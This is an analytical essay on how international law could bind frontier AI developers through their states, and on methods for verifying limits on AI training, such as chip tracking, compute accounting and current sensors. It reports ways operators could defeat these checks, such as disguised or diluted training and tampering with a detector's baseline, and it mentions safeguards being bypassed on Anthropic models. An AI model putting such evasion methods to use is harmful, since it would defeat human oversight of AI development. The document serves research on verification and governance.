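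Due diligence requires a state to make an effort, but not to guarantee a result. Under the law of the sea, a company that wants to mine the deep seabed needs a state to sponsor it. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that the sponsoring state must pass suitable laws and supervise the company, and that a state that does both properly is not liable for damage the company causes. The chamber added that riskier activities demand more care, and that the standard can rise as knowledge improves. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice likewise found that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters.

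*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. It finds human rights law a poor tool for binding companies directly, but argues that the right to life obliges states to take precautions whether a public body or a private firm controls an AI system's design. The Freiburg law professor Silja Vöneky similarly argues in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that states must reduce massive risks even when their probability is low or unclear.

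If they are right, the United States and China already have a duty to regulate frontier developers. The developers' own public warnings make it harder for either government to claim it could not foresee the danger. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, treat such warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

But a duty to take reasonable steps is much vaguer than a prohibition. One government could consider licensing reasonable while another settles for voluntary tests. They may also have nobody to settle the disagreement, since neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A court would usually rule only after the harm, which would be far too late for an engineered pandemic.

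### Making states answer for their companies

Treaty drafters can avoid some of these problems by spelling out what each state must do about its firms. For example, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would require each party to "prohibit and prevent all such development within their borders and jurisdictions", meaning development of superintelligence. This relies on national implementation but sets a demanding standard. A state that passed a law against superintelligence could still be in breach if it failed to stop a secret private project.

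The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies. The compromise, Article VI, gives states "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", including those of non-governmental entities, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". A government therefore cannot avoid responsibility by saying that a company acted alone. A 1972 convention makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault, which gives governments a financial reason to license launches carefully.

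The system can fail, as it did with Swarm Technologies, a small Californian start-up. In December 2017 the American communications regulator refused to license four of its satellites because they might be too small to track. Swarm launched them anyway a month later, on an Indian rocket, and eventually agreed to pay $900,000 to settle the case. The United States could punish Swarm because the company was American and needed licences for its later satellites, but by then the first four were already in orbit.

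An AI treaty modelled on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would make each state responsible for every frontier developer under its jurisdiction, and would require the state to authorise large training runs and keep supervising the company afterwards. Developers could still decide most matters for themselves, as satellite operators do. Article VI assigns authorisation and supervision to the "appropriate State Party", a phrase the Outer Space Treaty does not define. An AI treaty would have to be more specific, because a company could have its headquarters in California, train its model in the Gulf and employ its researchers in London.

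### Private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-developed system for checking private firms. Its drafters could not ban poisonous chemicals outright, because industry needs many of them. Phosgene, for example, killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Article II therefore defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, agriculture, research or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A company can legally hold a tonne of phosgene for its plastics factory, but it would have to explain why it was keeping the same amount in a warehouse if it had no customers.

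Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids states to do. The resulting laws can be broad. American prosecutors used the US law to charge a woman who had spread chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime. A universal prohibition on AI misuse could likewise bring ordinary fraud and harassment into international law if its drafters did not limit it to serious harm.

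Companies also have to declare what they make to a national authority, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The thresholds for declaration depend on how useful a chemical is for weapons and how widely industry uses it.

| Group | Example | Limit or yearly amount that triggers a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for permitted purposes only |
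| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | One tonne for this chemical, much less for the most toxic ones |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Urea, a fertiliser | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

OPCW inspectors then visit some of the declared sites. They give at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours for the two lower groups. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted travel, they made 241 industry inspections. Nearly 5,000 sites were open to inspection, so a typical site could expect a visit about once in twenty years, although inspectors visit Schedule 2 plants more often. Inspectors have found little sign of weapons work in private industry. This may be because companies comply, or because a cheat would be unlikely to use a declared plant.

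#### Protecting trade secrets

A member that suspects another of cheating at an undeclared site can request a challenge inspection. The accused state cannot simply refuse, but it can use managed access, which lets staff remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to rooms chosen at random. The state must then offer some other way to show that the hidden items are unrelated to the suspected cheating. Negotiated agreements also limit what inspectors can see at industrial plants they visit regularly. Inspectors must keep what they learn secret, and the OPCW classifies it.

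The United States gave itself extra protection in its implementing law, which lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Such exceptions make it hard to object when other members adopt similar ones, so each exception weakens the system for everyone. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

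Chemical companies mostly supported the convention. They had taken part in trial inspections while diplomats were still negotiating, so they knew roughly what to expect. They also had a commercial motive, because members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the convention. During the ratification debate in 1997, the American chemical manufacturers' association estimated that staying out would put up to $600 million a year in exports at risk, and inspections cost the companies less than losing that trade would have.

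Governments have committed the most serious known violations of the convention since then. Syria joined in 2013 and later used chemical weapons against its own people. Oversight of private plants did little to prevent this, and an AI agreement that covered companies but exempted government projects would have a similar gap.

### Why inspections failed for biology

The Biological Weapons Convention also defines banned weapons by their purpose and requires members to stop anyone on their territory from making them. It does not require company declarations or routine visits. From 1995 to 2001, diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have added both, along with investigations of suspected violations.

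PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, opposed routine visits to its members' plants. Its concern was reasonable, because a sample of a microbe that a company had spent years improving could give a competitor most of the product, whereas a sample of an industrial chemical often reveals little about how to make it cheaply. In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol, arguing that it would endanger confidential business information and national security without making cheating much easier to detect, and the negotiations collapsed.

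Industry opposition was only part of the reason the protocol failed. The American government also wanted to protect its own biodefence research, and some developing countries disliked the export controls that would have remained in place. European governments with large drug industries, including Britain and Germany, were ready to accept the protocol, so company opposition did not decide the matter there. In Washington, it gave a sceptical administration a respectable argument against the protocol.

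### How far the comparison with chemicals carries

AI training resembles the chemical industry in some ways: it takes place at large sites, uses specialised equipment, and has many legitimate purposes. Rules like those for chemicals could require declarations of computation above a threshold and checks at a sample of sites. Companies might also accept inspections if they helped design them and would otherwise lose access to markets.

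Once a model exists, biology is a better comparison than chemistry. The weights are like an improved microbe because anyone with a copy has the product and can make more of it, whereas a stolen drum of phosgene eventually runs out. Managed access would be harder to apply to a frontier developer than to a chemical plant, since hiding trade secrets from inspectors could also hide the training methods that a prohibition was meant to cover.

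A ban by purpose would also miss much of what worries people about AI. No frontier developer trains a model to start a pandemic, so a purpose test would leave the model legal and prohibit only its misuse. The test is even less suited to loss of control, which nobody intends. The convention's condition on types and quantities is more useful because officials could ask whether a training run was plausible for its declared purpose, just as they might ask why a small ink-maker needed 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol. A company that declared a medical image classifier and used 10^26 FLOP would need to explain why it used so much compute.

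An AI treaty could also combine a broad ban with a detailed list, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English town of Salisbury. The convention did not list Novichoks then, and an amended schedule took effect only in June 2020. Using one as a weapon was still illegal throughout, because the convention's general definition of chemical weapons covered it. For AI, a general prohibition could cover dangerous methods while experts updated a list of measurable thresholds. A 27-month delay in updating that list would be serious, though, because frontier models change much faster than nerve agents.

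Chemical companies gave up almost nothing they wanted to sell, since sarin has no civilian market, whereas a frontier developer's most dangerous capabilities may be very close to its most valuable ones. A model that can find and exploit unknown software weaknesses is useful to defenders for the same reason it is useful to criminals.

### Rules for those who stay outside

A treaty binds only its members, so a company could move to a country that never joined. After the discovery of a private smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan, the UN Security Council addressed this problem for weapons of mass destruction with Resolution 1540. The resolution, adopted in 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, binds all UN members without ratification. It requires them to prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They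 must therefore already outlaw a private group's use of an AI model to develop a biological weapon.

The resolution has not produced equally strong laws everywhere. A committee reviews national reports and arranges assistance, but it cannot punish a state for a weak law, and some governments lack the staff to write or enforce a good one. A similar resolution on AI would need support from the United States and China, because each could veto it. It would quickly extend an agreement between those two to all other states. Smaller states might reasonably object that the Council was legislating for them, and each of the five permanent members could veto any action against its own companies.

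The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to put pressure on countries that had not joined. Article 4 required members to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. A company that moved to a non-member country would lose most of its customers, so it gained little by moving. The restrictions were meant to change what countries did whether or not they joined, and members could exempt a non-member that met the protocol's limits and reported its data.

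Some companies violated the Montreal Protocol even though every country had joined it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had risen since 2012, and a second study the next year traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions then fell sharply. The protocol worked here because scientists could detect the gas from outside the country and the government was willing to act. Scientists could not detect a secret AI training run this way, because it emits no distinctive gas.

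### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues drew on such precedents in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed jurisdictional certification, in which a new International AI Organization would check whether a country's rules and enforcement met a common standard, and would certify the country rather than its companies. Each government would license and inspect its own developers by whatever methods it chose, as long as the results met the standard.

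Certification would matter because members would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. Civil aviation works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise their airlines, and the United States can stop an airline from starting new US routes if its home country falls below the standard.

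This arrangement respects sovereignty and keeps international officials out of most company files. But a government might certify its favourite developer too generously, as a lax aviation authority might ignore an airline's poor maintenance, so the international body would have to inspect some companies to check that the state was doing its job. An import ban on everything made with AI would be extremely hard to apply, since even a car or a pair of shoes could have been designed partly with AI. Other countries would probably not shut out American software if the United States lost its certificate.

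Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies on chips instead and proposes institutions that would build on each other. Each state would first regulate developers that train or have their headquarters on its territory. Companies would notify the government of large training runs and might eventually need approval before starting them. A company that refused oversight could not assemble many advanced chips. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor the national systems. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose systems the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training in a joint public-private project.

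The incentive would be strong because the supply of chips is concentrated. Belfield notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Withholding chips would work on both companies and countries. An article in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and security, similarly proposes that states regulate their own developers, share the benefits of safe AI and deny chips to those that refuse. Sharing the benefits would give poorer countries a reason to join that export controls alone would not.

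Belfield assumed, however, that progress would continue to depend on ever larger training runs, and conceded that his scenarios would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its frontier models needed no more than 10^26 FLOP is evidence against that assumption. China would also have to trust a system in which the United States and its allies control the main penalty.

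Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state in this rivalry. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that governments can constrain how frontier AI is developed and deployed in ways that others can verify and independently audit. If both claims hold, an agreement between two governments could cover most of the developers that matter. But restraint may not be rational for a company, because its investors would gain from being first while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. So each government would still have to make its companies comply.

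Countries without frontier developers could influence foreign ones by setting conditions on access to their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) presents Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr's argument that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil should admit only companies that accept testing before deployment and independent audits. This would affect American companies without Washington's consent, but it would give them no reason to change a model that they used only in-house.

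### The American restriction of June 2026

A government can control a developer very quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, and disabled both models for everyone that night.

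The department had apparently acted on information from another company. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. The letter gave no specific security reason. Anthropic called the response disproportionate and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

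Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department based the controls on a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never before claimed that letting someone use a model over the internet was an export. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that the model's weights can stay in the United States while customers worldwide use its capabilities, so officials had to stretch rules written for goods and technical information that cross borders.

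On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later his department lifted the controls. Gokkoyun (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The government never had to invoke a treaty or go to court.

In June, one letter from the United States government led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, therefore goes too far when it argues that no single state can effectively regulate a technology that operates across borders. But the United States could force the withdrawal only because Anthropic is American. It has no such power over DeepSeek, and no other country could have forced Anthropic to withdraw the models.

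The restriction was also a poor model for a universal prohibition. It depended on the user's nationality, although an American criminal could have misused the same flaw. Its terms covered only access and transfers, so Anthropic could have continued to train larger models with American staff. Rasser would replace such orders with a statutory agency that reviews every developer's models in the same way and has milder remedies than a shutdown. A treaty would need a similar agency in each major country, because other governments would have little confidence in a system that a minister could start or stop by letter.

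### Companies that move

A strict rule in one country gives developers a reason to leave. The seabed judges worried about "sponsoring States of convenience", countries that would attract mining companies with lax rules, as some attract ships with cheap registration. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with part of this problem by requiring members to apply their criminal law to their own citizens abroad, but it doesn't require the same for companies.

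Relocating a frontier developer would take more than changing its registered office, because it would also need enough power and computing infrastructure in the new location. Belfield estimates that a training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people. In *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution*, Turner (2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed about $900 billion in future commitments to buy or lease computing and infrastructure. Contracts on that scale would make it hard for a company to start again elsewhere.

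A smaller project could. Using the assumptions of the earlier examples, 10,000 chips would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in:

10^26 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about nine and a half months

At 2025 prices, the chips would cost roughly $300 million. Many countries could house and power them. Export controls would have to keep the chips out, because the treaty would have no force there.

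Companies also operate in several countries at once, so each government may see only part of what they do. A treaty could make the state where a developer has its headquarters and the state where the computers are jointly responsible. Each might then leave supervision to the other, so the treaty would have to name one to lead. Vöneky points out that existing law also doesn't settle whether the company, the state or both should pay when an AI model causes massive damage abroad.

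States may also face legal claims when they restrict a foreign-owned company. Turner describes how the Chinese owner of a Dutch chipmaker is seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands under an investment treaty, after the Dutch government intervened on national security grounds. A small country that closed a foreign developer's data centre could face a similar claim, even if it was carrying out an international prohibition. Drafters could reduce this risk by stating that the prohibition overrides investment treaties between members.

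### Governments that need the companies they regulate

International law can reach firms through the state only if the government is willing to restrain its own companies. Chemical regulators rarely depend on the plants they inspect, but governments increasingly use frontier models for intelligence, defence and administration. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the government could use its models. In June the government shut down the company's models as too dangerous. When Commerce eased that restriction, Reddie reports, government agencies were among those that regained access to Mythos 5.

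Dependence on private firms also affects what officials know. Modern machine learning began largely in publicly funded universities, but companies now build nearly all the leading models and employ many of the people who understand them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that Chinese spies have fuller access to American frontier models than the American government does. If so, the government would struggle to supervise these companies continuously, as an AI version of the Outer Space Treaty would require.

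Legislation could give it more access, but American lawmaking is slow. After the November 2026 elections, the Democrats will hold 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. Wiblin explains that an AI bill would normally need 60 votes there, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67, plus 290 in the House of Representatives. Approving a treaty also takes two-thirds of the senators present, and the president would still have to ratify it. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, so even a Congress that favoured a worldwide prohibition could not commit the United States to one without him.

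## Studies of how compliance could be verified

Even a government willing to bind its own developers would want evidence that other governments were doing the same. Verification means the methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that another is keeping an agreement. To verify a limit on AI training, inspectors need to know where the chips are and whether they are being used only for permitted work.

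Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They concluded that verification is probably feasible even at short notice if governments want it enough, but that most of the methods need years of research and development. Until then, physical access to data centres can often substitute for the missing technology.

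*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts to describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. This is expert judgement about systems that mostly do not exist yet, although researchers began to test some parts in 2026.

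### Counting and locating chips

The AI chip supply chain depends on TSMC, ASML and three makers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and halt production at any plant they could not track. Chip makers would have to reveal their customers and sales volumes, but developers would not have to reveal anything about their models. Tracking new chips would not account for the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips that already exist.

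*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ways to check that chips stay where they should, all of which the United States could introduce within about a year. It rates on-site inspection, in which officials check serial numbers against records, as established and highly effective, but also as the most invasive method. Inspection is also open to fraud. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China and replace them with non-working replicas that had copied serial-number stickers. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Because serial numbers can be copied, inspectors also need to confirm that the machines work.

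Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate live video. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random returns, in which an official picks a chip by serial number and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby embassy. This would be a small burden because data centres already remove faulty chips to replace them. No export control agency uses this method yet.

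A chip can also help to prove its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. Only that chip can answer, because each chip holds a unique secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Someone could cheat by adding delay, which makes the location less certain, or by using unusually fast lines, which make a distant chip seem nearer than ordinary traffic would suggest. Scher and Thiergart worry most that someone could extract the key and answer from elsewhere.

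This method reveals little beyond the chip's identity and rough location. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. The servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for the chip industry. But the method works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would miss chips stolen in transit.

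All these checks start from a list of known chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it then relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities. A verifier of an AI treaty would likewise have to look for undeclared data centres.

### How large a cluster could someone hide?

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The size of cluster that inspectors must be able to find follows from the time a cheat needs to reach that cap. On the earlier assumptions of 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation:

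time in seconds = 10^24 ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4)

The last column of the table below draws on Koopmanschap and Barten and assumes that the owner makes no special effort to hide the site.

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | About five years | Nothing unusual |
| 100 | 100 kW | Nine and a half months | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units |
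| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or large hotel |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Three days | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building, usually visible by satellite |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Seven hours | A very large site that would be difficult to conceal |

A cheat who was willing to wait a year would need only about 80 chips:

10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 79

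These would cost roughly $2.5 million at 2025 prices. Inspectors who could find every cluster of 1,000 chips or more would still miss a site that could break the cap in well under a year. To enforce the cap with confidence, they would have to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips, and even smaller ones if the violator was willing to take longer. This is why MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 chips.

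Satellites cannot detect the small number of chips needed to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 chips, more than 100 times as many as a cheat needs. Electricity records would not help much either, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 AI chips.

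The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the estimate assumes no concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined cheat could hide sites as large as 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Nobody knows how many chips are available for such a project. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those may belong to ordinary firms that attract little attention, but a million chips would be enough for more than 12,000 clusters of 80.

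A higher cap would be much easier to verify. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP. To reach that cap in a year, a developer breaking the ban would need about 80,000 chips, which satellite images would probably reveal. But a cap of 10^27 would have allowed every training run in Epoch AI's public records up to September 2026. Governments would have to choose between a low cap that inspectors could not fully check and a high cap that allowed much more capable models, and better algorithms would make that choice harder over time.

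Scher and Thiergart recommend verifying compliance mainly by tracking chips and their supply chain, because covert data centres may be too hard to find. They also warn that developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so several small clusters could share a prohibited run. A chip registry that started before a treaty took effect would leave fewer untracked chips for such a project.

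### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to check how its owner uses it. In compute accounting, the owner records every job, and inspectors check whether the records explain nearly all the available chip time. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm the use of 7 million, the remaining 200,000 could have performed:

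200,000 × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP

This is below MIRI's cap, but the unexplained time from four such months would exceed it. Inspectors would need to add up the gaps over the whole period in which someone could be training a model.

#### Repeating part of a training run

A developer's training records could be false. To check a declared training run, inspectors could ask the developer to save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data. They would then repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the run on other chips and compare the result with the next saved copy.

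Inspectors would not need to repeat everything. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, a random sample of 3,200 will very probably include at least one:

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%

In practice the comparison is harder, because the same calculation can give slightly different results when repeated, and a developer could hide cheating within the differences that inspectors tolerate. Baker and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem that a developer could design code or data to fool a partial repeat. The developer's code, data and weights would also have to enter a computing facility that both governments trusted not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

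#### Sensors

Some methods are meant to identify the type of work a chip is doing without inspecting any code. Training and inference (running a finished model) use a chip differently, and the difference shows up in its electrical current and other readings.

Two studies in 2026 trained software to recognise these patterns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from the chips themselves. Its data covered 93 training jobs (59 of them deliberately disguised as something else), 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs that did not involve AI. The software reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured a chip's current from outside and reached 97% on families of models that its software had not seen before.

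Both detectors did worse against some disguises they had not been trained on. The most effective disguise was training only a small add-on to a model and mixing that work with other activity. It cut detection to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's study and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp brought detection back to at least 98% with a second test that looked for each update to the model. But that test depended on knowing about the disguise, and a government trying to cheat would look for one that inspectors did not know.

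Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of one Nvidia H200 chip while it did permitted work, then had software flag anything that looked different, so the software needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

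Kimpson then showed that an operator could defeat the detector by secretly training a model while inspectors record what permitted work looks like. These recordings set the alarm's sensitivity, and adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of them was enough to hide one of the disguised runs completely. The detector still caught ordinary training, so it would have appeared to work in a simple test. Inspectors would have to supervise the initial recordings closely and later test the detector with disguised training of their own.

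These studies are stronger than most work on verification because they report real measurements, but their experiments were small. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips. None of his disguises adapted to the detector, and he did not test the diluted training that had worked best in the two earlier studies.

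Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy an operation uses depends on the numbers a chip is multiplying and the format it stores them in. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else. In their tests on Nvidia A100 chips, a cheating run used the same energy as an honest one while hiding extra computation equal to as much as 41% of the machine's capacity.

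Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty to about 6% of capacity if they could also repeat the declared work, observe the chip's clock speed and rule out unrealistic kinds of hidden work. They currently have no reliable way to observe the clock speed. A power meter is therefore useful alongside other checks but weak evidence by itself.

#### Cables and chips

Inspectors could also monitor or restrict communication between chips. Training across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are small. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The owner could still serve customers but not efficiently train a large model. This would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. It would do little to stop a project that needed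 only 80 chips, so it suits a high cap better than MIRI's lower one.

Network taps would go further by copying the data that chips exchange and comparing it with the declared work. A related design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

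Security features built into chips could ultimately give the most precise evidence, according to Baker and colleagues. Some Nvidia chips already have a secure enclave, a sealed-off area that runs software the machine's operator cannot read or alter. An enclave could record which code and model a chip had used. But existing enclaves may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. A government would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is a serious obstacle for China when the manufacturer is American.

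Cloud companies that rent out chips could check their customers as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this comparison is limited because some companies run AI on their own premises, where no intermediary sees the work.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Whistleblower programmes could reveal almost any violation that employees know about, including a secret data centre or false training records, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the American programme for securities fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone reporting a government's own project would take a much greater risk, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

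The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know about the project. If each person had, for example, an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87% with 200 people and less than 10% with ten. A small cluster needs few staff, and AI models that do research could reduce the number further. Whistleblowing is least reliable when the cheat is a government, which is also the most dangerous case, because a government can choose loyal people and threaten them.

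Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials and look for inconsistencies. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff. However, interviews work only if people cannot lie convincingly. The CIA and the National Security Agency polygraph all their personnel, but scientists have not established that these tests are reliable. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look.

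National intelligence agencies can search for undeclared projects using satellites, intercepted messages, financial records and informants. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use its own technical means of surveillance and forbade interference with them. An AI treaty could do the same. But agencies rarely want to reveal how they know something, so other countries may be unable to check an accusation before they decide whether to act on it.

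### Verifying a ban on research

MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable. Scher examines how inspectors could verify compliance with such a ban, without settling which research it should cover.

Computation is a less reliable sign of research than of large training runs. Scher cites a study of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half had taken fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight chips could perform that many operations in less than four days:

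10^21 ÷ (8 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 310,000 seconds

Such an experiment would fall below MIRI's reporting threshold for training and its limit on unmonitored clusters. Scher knows of no method that could find all clusters this small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth using, and inspectors have a better chance of noticing these larger experiments.

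The number of people who can advance the frontier is also limited. Scher puts it in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to know who many of them are. He expects a legal ban to deter most of them, along with their investors, and informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. The figure is also an average, and the people who continued might include a well-funded government team.

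Automation weakens this advantage. AI models may soon do most AI research, and copying them is far easier than recruiting experts. A secret project might then need only chips and a stolen or publicly available model. But inspectors could monitor AI models much more closely than people, with fewer legal and moral objections. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban because they could run both the experiments and the AI researchers.

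He lists 28 measures in four groups. By his own account, five of them support compliance but are not verification in the usual sense.

- **Covert projects.** Eight measures aim to find or discourage these, including whistleblowing, intelligence gathering, international search warrants and sting operations.
- **Declared organisations.** Twelve measures apply to known developers and chip companies. They include automated code review, resident auditors, advance approval of research plans, and monitoring of employees' work devices.
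- **Declared chips.** Five measures check whether known chips are running prohibited experiments, new training methods, or AI models that are doing banned research.
- **Spread of knowledge and models.** Three measures would limit the development and spread of AI models that can do AI research, and protect existing algorithms and data.

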